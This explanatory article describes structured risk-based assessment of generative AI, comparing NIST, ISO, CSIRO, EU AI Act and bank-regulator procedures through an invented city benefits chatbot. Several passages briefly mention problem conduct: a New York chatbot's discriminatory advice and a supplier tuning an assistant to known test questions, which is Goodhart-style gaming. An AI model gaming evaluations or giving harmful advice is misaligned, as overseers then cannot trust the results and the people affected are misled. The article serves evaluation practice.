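# Structured risk-based assessment of the ethics and reliability of generative AI systems

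## What is a structured risk-based assessment, and what is it meant to establish?

A structured risk-based assessment is a procedure for deciding whether a generative AI system is fit for a particular use. Assessors describe the system and the use, work out who could be harmed and how, choose measures for those harms, run tests in stages, and reach a conclusion such as approve, approve with conditions or reject. The assessment is structured because assessors settle their questions, the order of work, the evidence they will accept and the rules for judging it before they know any results. It is risk-based because they spend the most effort where harm is most likely or would be most severe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of methods for assessing AI risks, found no standard process or shared vocabulary. Some bodies call their method a framework, others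 call it a toolkit, and some of the same activities are also called audits.

### Models, systems and uses

A generative AI system is a model that produces text, images or other content, together with the instructions, data sources, tools, filters, interface and human checks around it. People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between them ambiguous and inconsistent. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model likewise becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface.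 Who is to blame can depend on this distinction. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material, because components of the app, rather than the underlying model, had elicited it.

Take a city whose website has a chat assistant for residents who want to know whether they are eligible for housing benefit. The assistant answers 5,000 questions a month. It runs on a language model that the city bought in, and it looks up the city's own rules before it answers. The harm the city fears most is that the assistant tells an eligible resident that they do not qualify, and the resident never applies. (The city, its assistant and all figures about them are invented.)

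An assessor can approve or reject a generative AI model only as part of a system with an intended use, which includes the task, the users, the people affected and the setting. For example, a city could use the same purchased model to draft press notices and to answer residents' questions about benefits. An editor can correct a mistake in a draft notice in a few minutes. A mistake about benefits goes straight to a resident who asked because they didn't know the rules, and who is therefore poorly placed to notice it.

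European law works in a similar way. Under the AI Act, evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits on behalf of an authority is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, has two chatbots that would look much alike on screen. One answers a case handler's legal questions about whether a particular applicant should receive care benefits, and it is high-risk. The other supplies the case handler with facts such as the applicant's age, and it falls under an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The invented assistant could plausibly land on either side of the high-risk line, depending on whether it explains the rules or tells residents whether they personally meet them. (The high-risk duties will not bind systems for public authorities until August 2030, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*,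 a law firm's guide.)

### Risk, harm and the ethical questions

A harm is a bad effect on a person, group, organisation or society. Risk is the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity, and the legal definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* has the same two parts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write a simple version as a formula:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

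Risk is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by how bad it is on average when it does. The average can mislead, because many small annoyances can produce the same number as one eviction. Pan and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering) are benign, while a few are catastrophic.

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number or a category, and the choice of metric matters. Suppose that 2,000 of the assistant's 5,000 monthly questions come from eligible residents, each asking once, and that it wrongly tells 1 in 100 of them that they do not qualify. That is 20 people a month, or 240 a year. If every other answer is right, the assistant's overall accuracy is 99.6%, which would satisfy most buyers. The same transcripts also give the share of eligible residents who are told they do not qualify, and only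 this second metric measures the error that worries the city.

One such answer can do serious harm, because people who apply for housing assistance typically depend on it and are vulnerable in relation to the authority, as *Recital 58* of the AI Act notes. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, a test built from questions that people might put to the British government, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) warn that the consequences of wrong information could be severe and "likely invisible". If a resident believes the wrong answer, they neither apply nor complain. The model's supplier may see no risk worth mentioning, which is why the Ada Lovelace Institute wants every assessment to address the question "a risk to who?"

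The ethical part of an assessment covers specific ways the assistant might harm people. It might treat them unfairly, such as by failing more often when they write in a second language. It might mishandle private information, since people who ask about housing benefit type in their income, their illnesses and the state of their marriage. It might deceive them by passing for a caseworker or by sounding certain about a guess. Residents might also lose the chance to appeal, because a chat message may not count as a formal decision.

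Generative AI can also harm people who aren't using it. New York City opened a chatbot in 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. When journalists tested it the next year, it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). A landlord who followed that answer would have harmed tenants who never saw it. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, and by February 2026 it had taken the chatbot down.

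A test can measure how much more often the assistant fails people who write in a second language, but someone has to judge how large a gap the city may tolerate and how many false hopes it should accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. *On a Risk-Based Assessment Approach to AI Ethics Governance* (Lütge, Hohma and colleagues, 2022) observes that people perceive a risk according to how much they value what is at stake, so perceptions vary somewhat with culture. Choosing what to test also requires judgement. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) states that "evaluations are not neutral", because nobody can test everything and whatever assessors choose to examine takes attention away from something else.

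*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) documents how a Dutch project chose what to evaluate in language models for government. Its researchers first consulted experts and the users of an organisation's internal chat assistant. Bias, factual accuracy, openness about the limits of the model's knowledge and the ability to simplify official prose received the highest priority. Political bias and the handling of violent or harmful language received lower priority. Another authority could defend the reverse order and might then prefer a different model.

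### Two kinds of reliability, and validity

When someone calls an AI system "reliable", or says it passed a reliable test, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

System reliability is how dependably a system does its intended task under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average accuracy on a benchmark does not supply these. One reason is that the chance of at least one error grows with repeated use. If the assistant gets a given question right 90% of the time and five residents ask it, the chance that all five receive the right answer is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, assuming independent errors. An assistant can also be consistent but unreliable, for example if it always looks up last year's income limit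 and so makes the same mistake every time. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and hands the question to a person. They also hold that the evidence covers only the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt, model or tool requires retesting whatever it affects.

Measurement reliability concerns the assessors and their instruments. It is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different assessors, give the same result. If two caseworkers grade the same 200 transcripts, and one marks "you may not qualify, please call the office" as a wrongful refusal while the other marks it as sensible caution, they will report different error rates for the same assistant. The problem extends beyond human graders. Pan and colleagues note that rankings of AI agents, and decisions to deploy them, change with the sample of tasks, the mix of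 difficulty and the choice of judge.

Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Suppose the caseworkers now agree on every transcript and the assistant scores very well, but benefits staff wrote the test questions and stated household size and monthly income in each one. Real residents write "lost my job can i get help w rent". The score may be a sound measure of how the assistant handles well-formed questions, but even with perfect agreement between graders, it would not show that residents get correct advice. The US standards agency NIST gives a more general example, in which people claim that a system can reason mathematically when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. Social scientists have long worried about this problem under the name of construct validity, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) suggests that they and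 computer scientists may misunderstand each other because they approach measurement so differently.

### The steps, and the alternatives

An assessment has five steps. The assessors first define which version of the system they are assessing, for which task, for whom and in what setting. They then list the harms that this use could cause and rank them by risk. For each harm that matters, they choose a metric and decide what result would be acceptable. For example, a city might decide in advance how many wrongful refusals per thousand eligible residents would rule out an AI assistant. The assessors then test the system in stages, usually with the cheaper and safer tests first. They start with stored questions that have known answers, then move to red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, and then to field testing with ordinary residents in realistic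 conditions. A bad enough result at one stage can end the process before anyone is exposed to the next. Finally, the assessors combine the results into an overall judgement, using the rules they set at the start.

The city could avoid this work by picking the model with the best score on a standard benchmark, a fixed set of questions with the same answer key for every model. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for government information, tested ten models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. The best model picked exactly the right set of options 78.3% of the time. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. Newer models have since appeared, so the model scores are probably out of date.

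Mean accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, but the models varied widely. One did slightly better on local questions, while another lost 22.5 percentage points. A good overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle one city's rules. Liu and colleagues also attributed 72.1% of all failures to not finding the right source rather than to gaps in what the models knew. In the invented assistant, the lookup component finds the source, so a benchmark that ran the bought-in model with a different search tool would not test the component that may cause most of the failures.

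The city could instead ask an experienced benefits adviser to spend an afternoon with the assistant and give a holistic judgement, based directly on everything they saw, without scoring the parts separately. This costs little, and a good adviser may notice problems that are not on any list of harms. Lütge and colleagues criticise existing assessment tools for undervaluing expert intuition. But nobody can easily reconstruct which answers swayed the adviser, and a colleague with different habits might have asked about other things. A structured assessment leaves a record that others can check and dispute, though whether its verdict is more accurate is a separate, empirical question.

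### What the approach borrowed, and the case for a science of evaluation

Most of this approach predates AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that impact assessment has a long history in finance, environmental studies, cybersecurity and data protection. Those fields established the habit of asking before launch who will be affected, planning how to reduce the harm, and keeping open the option not to go ahead. Safety engineering supplied more technical tools, including failure mode and effects analysis, which Pan and colleagues adapt to AI. In this analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, along with the causes, warning signs and controls. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST drafts a four-stage method for testing AI systems.

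Weidinger and colleagues want the field to go further and build a science of evaluation. They complain that static benchmarks often lack validity for real use, and that case-by-case audits and red teaming rarely scale into anything systematic. A science, on their account, has theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and findings that generalise, and it refines its instruments over time. They draw three lessons from older fields:

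- Evaluation should track performance in the real world, before and after release. Drug developers must complete staged tests before they expose vulnerable patients, and reports of side effects after release led to a warning and an adjusted dosage of the COVID-19 vaccine for young males.
- Metrics should change as understanding grows. Car safety began with the errors of drivers, moved on to the "crashworthiness" of the vehicle, and in Europe came to include pedestrians and cyclists.
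- Somebody has to pay for institutions. Running one broad suite of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of specialised computing for the open ones.

Weidinger and colleagues grant that generative AI is harder to test than a car. Developers design it to be open-ended, so there is often no single task to measure. The same input can produce different outputs. People may also form long relationships with it, whose effects change over time. Existing evaluations fell far short of addressing these difficulties. They cite a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

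The position paper argues mainly by analogy. It offers no trial in which evaluations designed this way predicted harm better than the benchmarks they would replace. The analogy with medicine also fits the invented city poorly, because the city's residents may not notice the harm. Patients with chest pain after a vaccination know that something is wrong, and they or their doctor can report it, but a resident whom the assistant has wrongly turned away has no reason to suspect an error. A register of incidents could therefore stay empty while 20 people a month went without their benefit. To find them, the city itself would have to check a sample of the assistant's refusals against the rules.

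## Which procedures have been published, and how do they differ?

Published procedures differ mainly in how many of the five steps they cover and whether they require testing the system. Some consist almost entirely of questions for an assessor to answer. Others explain how to assemble a set of tests but don't specify which tests to include. In nearly all of them, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system also assesses it and sets its own limit on acceptable harm.

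### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

The broadest procedure is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, issued in January 2023 for voluntary use. It divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks and which policies apply. Under "map", it describes the system and its setting and identifies what could go wrong. Under "measure", it analyses and tracks those risks, with numbers where it can. Under "manage", it decides which risks to deal with first and whether the system should go ahead.

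NIST words the functions as outcomes and lets each organisation choose how to reach them. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, counts 72 outcomes in 19 categories. One of them, as reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *US*, is that the organisation has documented the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output. The city could meet this by recording that its assistant has no access to residents' case files and that no caseworker reads an answer before the resident does, both of which greatly affect the risk of a wrongful refusal. But it could also claim to have met the outcome by writing only "outputs may be inaccurate and users should take care".

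Under the measure function, organisations should record which risks they cannot or will not measure, and involve people who did not build the system. NIST explicitly declines to say how much risk is tolerable. Two cities could therefore both follow the framework and collect the same evidence about the same assistant, yet one could launch it and the other drop it.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with twelve risks and just over 200 suggested actions. Several of the risks apply directly to the assistant, including confabulation (false content presented confidently), data privacy, harmful bias, components bought from other companies, and "human-AI configuration", which covers problems such as people trusting a fluent answer too readily. Others, such as help with making chemical or nuclear weapons, hardly matter for housing benefit.

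The twelve entries are useful prompts, but some describe what a system does, such as confabulation, and others describe what happens to a person, such as a loss of privacy. An assessor who enters "confabulation: medium" in a risk register has not yet worked out who gets hurt. The assessor has to separate confabulations that have different consequences. If the assistant gives the wrong opening hours, a resident wastes a morning, but if it gives the wrong income limit, a resident may lose a year of rent support.

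NIST is now revising the framework, partly for political reasons. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) now notes at the top that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) are closely related to those subjects, but how much the revision will change the profile is unclear. An assessor who treats the list as complete would stop checking for any risk that the revision removed. The city has reason to test whether its assistant fails more often for second-language writers, whatever the next edition contains.

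### TEVV-Athlon

The framework calls for testing but doesn't explain how to build a test programme. On 7 August 2026, NIST published a draft method for building one, called TEVV-Athlon. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use. If the specification contains last year's income limit, an assistant that applies that limit passes verification but fails validation. The definitions of these terms are apparently not settled, since NIST invited comments on them.

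The method has four stages. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, a commentary by a consultant on technology risk, stresses that the organisation's objectives come first and that everything else follows from them. For the city, the stages might run like this:

1. Articulate and organize. The city states what it needs to find out, for example whether eligible residents get correct advice, and arranges the evaluation around that question.
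2. Define and construct. It decides what to measure and how, and assembles the tests.
3. Apply and measure. It runs the tests on the assistant and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It works out what the data mean for the decision, including what they leave uncertain.

The first two stages produce a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of tests made for one organisation's purposes, much as a decathlon is a set of contests. Its three kinds of parts are Events, Tools and Blocks. The system goes through Events with the help of Tools, and these produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. If the concept is correct advice for eligible residents, the Events could be a run of 400 stored questions and a supervised trial at one housing office. The Tools could be software that records the conversations and a grading sheet. One Block could be the share of eligible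 residents told by the assistant that they do not qualify, and another could be the share of doubtful cases it passes to a caseworker.

Laying the parts out this way makes gaps easier to see. If the city lists "equal treatment of second-language writers" as a concept and then finds that no Event includes such writers, it has caught the omission before spending money on tests. A list of benchmark scores would not reveal this kind of gap, because it starts from the tests that already exist.

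The draft does not contain a standard list of tests that every system must pass, so the city has to choose both the Events and the limits. If the assistant wrongly refuses 4 of 400 eligible residents in the stored questions, its rate is 10 per thousand. A city with a limit of 5 per thousand would reject it, while a city with an otherwise identical TEVV-Athlon but a limit of 20 per thousand would approve it.

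Marks regards this flexibility as part of the draft's value. Organisations tend to treat any established framework as a checklist, and completing it then matters more to them than learning from it. NIST also warns in the draft about Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a supplier who knows the city's 400 questions can tune the assistant to answer them well. Marks would ask four questions about any evaluation: what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test.

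These are good questions, but flexibility also has drawbacks that Marks discusses only briefly. An organisation that designs its own tests can make them too easy, deliberately or not. If two suppliers each build their own TEVV-Athlon, their results will also be hard to compare, which is a problem for a city choosing between their assistants. The city could write one set of Events and run both products through it, but it would have to pay for this itself.

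Comments on the August draft closed on 6 October 2026. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December, but the evidence is weak. On 4 December, NIST's overview of its work in this area, *SI measurement and evaluation*, listed neither a later version nor the August draft. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's name for AI since an executive order in the autumn of 2026.) TEVV-Athlon's terms will probably change.

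### Impact assessments and banks of questions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025 as guidance for organisations that develop, supply or use AI systems. It starts from the people affected. One part covers when to carry out an assessment, who does it, who approves it, and when to repeat it. The other covers the written record, in which assessors describe the system, its data, its intended uses and its setting. They identify the people it may affect, then set out the likely benefits and harms, the ways the system could fail or people could misuse it, and the measures planned in response. An annex provides a template.

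This template would probably help the city notice people whom a test of the assistant's answers would miss, such as residents who have a son or neighbour type their questions, and caseworkers who may have to deal with residents who arrive with a wrong answer on their phones. The template also has room for benefits, which matter to the decision because a resident who can get an answer at eleven at night may apply when they otherwise would not have. But an assessor can complete the whole template without asking the assistant a single question. An entry such as "Wrongful refusal: unlikely" could be based on a pilot with 1,000 residents or on somebody's impression from a sales demonstration. Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a companion standard on managing AI that requires impact assessments, but not against ISO/IEC 42005 itself.

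The Responsible AI Question Bank, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, is more detailed. It contains more than 200 questions under the country's eight AI ethics principles, which include fairness, privacy and contestability (people's ability to challenge an outcome). General questions lead to specific ones. In the city's case, an assessor might first ask whether residents can challenge what the assistant tells them, then ask who reads complaints and whether the screen explains how to make one. The links between general and specific questions are meant to connect managers' broad answers to the details that engineers know, so that departments do not each assess only their own part of the system. The assessor then uses the answers to draw up a list of risks.

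Answers to a questionnaire of this kind can be unreliable because respondents apply different standards. One project manager may say that the assistant has been tested for bias after trying ten questions in Polish, while another may say that it hasn't because a trial with 300 questions was inconclusive.

CSIRO's own researchers had already found that existing frameworks relied mainly on assessors' subjective answers to questions and checklists. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. It recorded which ethical principles each framework covered, who it was for, which stages of a system's life it addressed and how assessors were to reach their results. The paper compared documents, so it shows what the frameworks required of assessors, and a conscientious team may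 well have done more. The frameworks also predate most of the procedures written for generative AI.

Since then, the American documents have moved towards testing. Pre-deployment testing is a main concern of NIST's generative AI profile, and TEVV-Athlon consists of tests. In its ARIA pilot, NIST tried an index of how robust applications are across real-world contexts. NIST concedes that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge" (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice for a separate draft that was open for comment until the end of March 2026). For the same reason, NIST proposed in 2025 that an international standard on AI testing should help people design an approach rather than prescribe particular methods.

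Impact assessment has changed less. ISO/IEC 42005 and the finished Question Bank both came out after the mapping study, and both still depend on assessors' written answers to prompts. IEEE's draft standard P3396 and the Australian government's scoring tables focus on ranking harms. The 2023 finding therefore no longer describes the whole field, but it still fits a large part of it.

Testing still involves subjective judgement, but that judgement is easier to challenge than an untested rating of "unlikely". A critic who thinks the test questions were too tidy can write messier ones and run the test again.

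### Where the law requires an assessment

The procedures described so far are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. It sorts systems by risk and prohibits some uses. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the prohibitions have since 2 December 2026 included systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk uses are lawful but come with extensive duties. For a third group, the main duty is transparency, so users of a chat assistant must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems have no special duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law treats general-purpose models, such as the one the city bought, separately and according to their capabilities.

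Two assessments apply to high-risk systems. The first is the job of the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must identify and reduce risks and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it has already defined. This requirement is the clearest legal counterpart to the idea of setting the rules before the results are known. The Act leaves the choice of thresholds to the provider, which in most cases also does the final check that the system complies.

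The second is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It falls on certain deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system, and public bodies are the main group. Before first use, a deployer has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
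- what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the supervising authority. Article 27 does not require the deployer to run its own tests. The European Commission is to supply a questionnaire for the assessment, and it asked for comments on a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

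If the city's assistant tells residents whether they personally qualify, and therefore counts as high-risk, the city may have to do both. It bought the model but built the assistant and runs it under its own name, which would plausibly make it the provider as well as the deployer. A city that bought a finished assistant from a supplier would have only the deployer's duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These may settle some of the doubtful cases.

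None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The fundamental rights impact assessment is one of these duties, so it is delayed too. The later date of August 2030 for public authorities is best understood as a grace period for systems already in service when the duties begin. A city that launches in 2027 could therefore have almost three years longer to comply than one that launches in 2028. Data protection law already applies, so a service that collects people's incomes and illnesses may well need a data protection impact assessment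 today.

American banks have long had guidance on checking the models they use for such things as credit scores. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, revised that guidance with two other agencies in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers. A bank could therefore find detailed advice in it on validating the formula that scores a mortgage application, but not on validating the chat assistant that explains the decision to the applicant.

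The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human control and testing. The OCC suggests sorting systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency they are given and how much human oversight they receive. Technical sophistication counts for less, so a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves.

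### The procedures side by side

The city could combine several of these procedures, using an impact assessment to help find the harms and TEVV-Athlon to help organise the tests. It would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals are too many, since none of the procedures sets that limit.

| Procedure | Object assessed | Who assesses | Tests required? | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
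| AI Risk Management Framework with generative AI profile | An AI system and the way an organisation manages its risks | The organisation, with people who did not build the system | Recommended, with the method left open | Documented risks and a decision on whether to proceed |
| TEVV-Athlon (draft) | An AI system, in relation to the organisation's objectives | The organisation | Yes, of its own design | Test data and their interpretation, without a standard pass mark |
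| ISO/IEC 42005 | The effects of an AI system on people and society | The organisation | No | A written impact assessment |
| Responsible AI Question Bank | An AI project or system | Managers and project staff | No | Answers and a list of risks |
| AI Act: provider's duties | A high-risk system | Usually the provider | Yes, against thresholds set beforehand | Technical documentation and a declaration of conformity |
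| AI Act: fundamental rights impact assessment | One deployer's use of a high-risk system | The deployer, often a public body | No | A completed questionnaire for the authority |
| OCC examiner framework | A bank's use of AI | Bank examiners | No, but testing is one of the topics | The examiner's judgement |

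## How are the system and its intended use described?

Assessors first record the exact version of every part of the system and what people will use it for. They also record foreseeable misuses and the uses they rule out. If the city doesn't specify all of this, it won't know later which assistant its test results apply to.

### Freezing the system

*EnterpriseVal*, a method that Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) tried out in a global bank, turns this description into a formal object with two halves. The first half is the system:

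σ = ⟨M, P, Φ, U, Γ, H⟩

M is the model with its settings, P the prompts and policies, Φ the way the system retrieves and remembers information, U its tools and permissions, Γ its filters, verification steps and logs, and H the people who review its work or take over from it. Assessors freeze all six before testing, and any later change calls for a new evaluation. Because H is part of the system, two cities with identical software have different systems if a caseworker reads every answer in only one of them. Ali and colleagues would also test the caseworker, by planting errors and counting how many the caseworker catches. They conjecture that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent, well-cited drafts, but have not yet run the experiment.

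A well-meant change to the instructions can make a system worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small language models. On 30 test cases that required answers from retrieved documents with proper citations, one model passed 26 before the change and 9 after it. Other prompt changes, which specified the output format more strictly, improved both models at extracting data. Two small models and 30 cases per task are a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect in a commercial system, but they are enough to show that an added instruction needs testing.

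Changing the data sources can alter a system's safety as well as its accuracy. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with related articles that did not, and with random harmless articles. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when they had the article containing the answer. Qwen 2.5 was the third safest model without documents and the least safe with that article.

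Evidence is mixed on whether retrieving harmless documents makes a model less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reported that Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when it retrieved safe documents, compared with 0.3% without retrieval. In the newer experiment, related articles made Qwen 2.5 less safe, but three other models stayed about as safe as before or became safer. The test questions were about topics such as explosives, so the percentages don't carry over to benefits advice. But the city can't rely on safety results from its supplier's tests of the model without documents, because the assistant also reads the city's rulebook.

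The model can also change without any action by the city. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested the same API endpoint (the address at which software reaches a model) twice, two months apart, and found a complete reversal in behaviour. They also found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times more often in the ordinary chat window than through the API, where researchers usually run their tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, though a single failure could be chance.

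Customers can't easily confirm that a model has stayed the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine label their versions, but only five document a label that lets customers pin a fixed snapshot. None lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation. The label "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Filters also vary by seller. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. The city should therefore record the host as well as the model, and pin a snapshot if it can.

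EnterpriseVal's rule would require the city to start a new evaluation every time someone corrected a typing error in the rulebook. Abraham and Bucknall propose a graduated scheme in which providers would fully re-evaluate a system after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, write new documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and disclose a changed component, such as a prompt or filter. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and disclosure alone would not be enough for the city, since one changed prompt did so much damage in Commey's test. Commey recommends storing 50 to 200 cases and running them after every change. The city could do that, and repeat the more expensive tests if the results differ or if the change affects what the assistant can do or who checks it.

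### Grading the depth of the assessment

The second half of EnterpriseVal's formal object is the use case:

⟨T, S, G, R, a, c⟩

T is a sample of tasks, S the documents that the system may use, G the specification for reference answers written by experts, and R the grading rules. The last two entries are grades. Autonomy, a, runs from 0 for answering questions to 4 for acting on other systems with review only afterwards. Consequence, c, runs from 1 for internal, reversible errors to 4 for regulatory, customer or financial harm. Together they set the depth of the assessment, where the brackets mean rounding up:

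E = ⌈(a + c) / 2⌉

Each level keeps the requirements of the one below:

- E1 requires graders to check at least 100 units of output, such as sentences, against the permitted sources.
- E2 adds a measure of agreement between graders, confidence intervals (ranges that allow for chance in the sample) and at least two runs of each task.
- E3 adds a measure of how often the system succeeds on every one of at least four attempts, a limit on the cost of each success, and detailed logs.
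- E4 adds a full set of adversarial tests, independent validation and monitoring after launch.

The housing-benefit assistant belongs in the highest consequence tier, but its autonomy level is less clear. If it is treated as a system that only answers questions, its level is 0, which leads to E2. It could also be rated level 2, which covers systems that use tools for retrieval and rule checks, because it looks up the city's rules. That rating leads to E3. Neither rating leads to independent validation (E4), which requires an autonomy level of at least 3 even in the highest consequence tier.

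A framework for engineers would probably give the assistant a higher grade. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) also combines autonomy with impact, but its autonomy scale depends on who is in charge. At level 0 the model assists a person, at level 1 it makes suggestions that a person must approve, at level 2 it works under supervision, and at level 3 people use its output without further checks. Combined with low, medium or high impact, these levels give four grades of risk. A tool that suggests better wording for technical requirements is low risk, because an engineer approves each change. A system that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to their situation is high risk, because they can't check the answer. The housing-benefit assistant closely resembles this second system and would presumably get the same grade.

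Otten and colleagues' scale suits the city better because the feared harm happens when a resident believes a wrong answer that nobody has checked. EnterpriseVal is more precise about what each grade requires. Otten and colleagues call for "comprehensive validation", fallback mechanisms and explanations of the system's output, but give no sample sizes. The city could take its grade from Otten and colleagues' framework and its list of tests from EnterpriseVal.

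Neither grid accounts for how many people use the system. Otten and colleagues borrow from car-safety standards, which consider severity, controllability and exposure. They match impact to severity and autonomy to controllability, but no axis covers exposure. An assistant that answers 50 questions a month therefore gets the same grade as one that answers 5,000.

There is very little evidence that either grid assigns the right depth of assessment. Otten and colleagues offer two worked examples and say the framework still needs validation. Ali and colleagues placed three of the bank's workflows on their grid, which shows that people in a large organisation can use it. They did not test whether a deeper assessment would have caught more failures, or whether a shallower one would have been enough. The pilot also fell short of the levels the grid assigned, because the bank did not record sample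 sizes, confidence intervals or agreement between graders. The formula gives one step of autonomy the same weight as one step of consequence, and nothing in the pilot supports this weighting.

The bank benefited from writing its descriptions first. Staff discovered that one workflow was designed to have the model score its own hallucinations, and that they had reversed a pair of thresholds in another.

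### Can practitioners classify their own systems?

A grade also depends on people applying its definitions correctly. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how practitioners classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. They built a web tool with branching questions. Users first determined whether the Act applied and whether the system counted as AI, then worked through the Act's risk categories. The tool provided definitions, worked examples, links to the Act and an expert's contact details.

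All 78 participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. Eleven brought a real AI project and shared their screens while at least two researchers watched. Their projects ranged from a chatbot for cybersecurity questions to software that detects fights on trains. The other 67 used the tool alone after a short tutorial. The tool logged their clicks and the time they spent on each question, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

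The observed participants struggled with the Act's vocabulary, including the term "AI system". "Safety component" was especially hard, partly because other EU laws define it differently. When answering the tool's questions about prohibited practices, several participants thought about how someone could misuse their system instead of what it was for, and this often led to a wrong classification. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about product law, which covers whether any of 20 other EU laws requires an outside body to assess the product.

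Schnitzer and colleagues don't report how often practitioners get the answer wrong. They also don't measure disagreement, and could hardly have done so, since participants brought their own systems. Of the ten observed participants who answered a follow-up survey, only half said they felt confident using the tool as a self-service aid, even though researchers had been there to answer some of their questions.

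Participants opened the definitions and examples most often. Only 6 of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, yet access to an expert got the highest rating in the questionnaire. Opinions on it were divided, probably because an expert matters a lot only to someone who is stuck. References to the Act's wording helped least.

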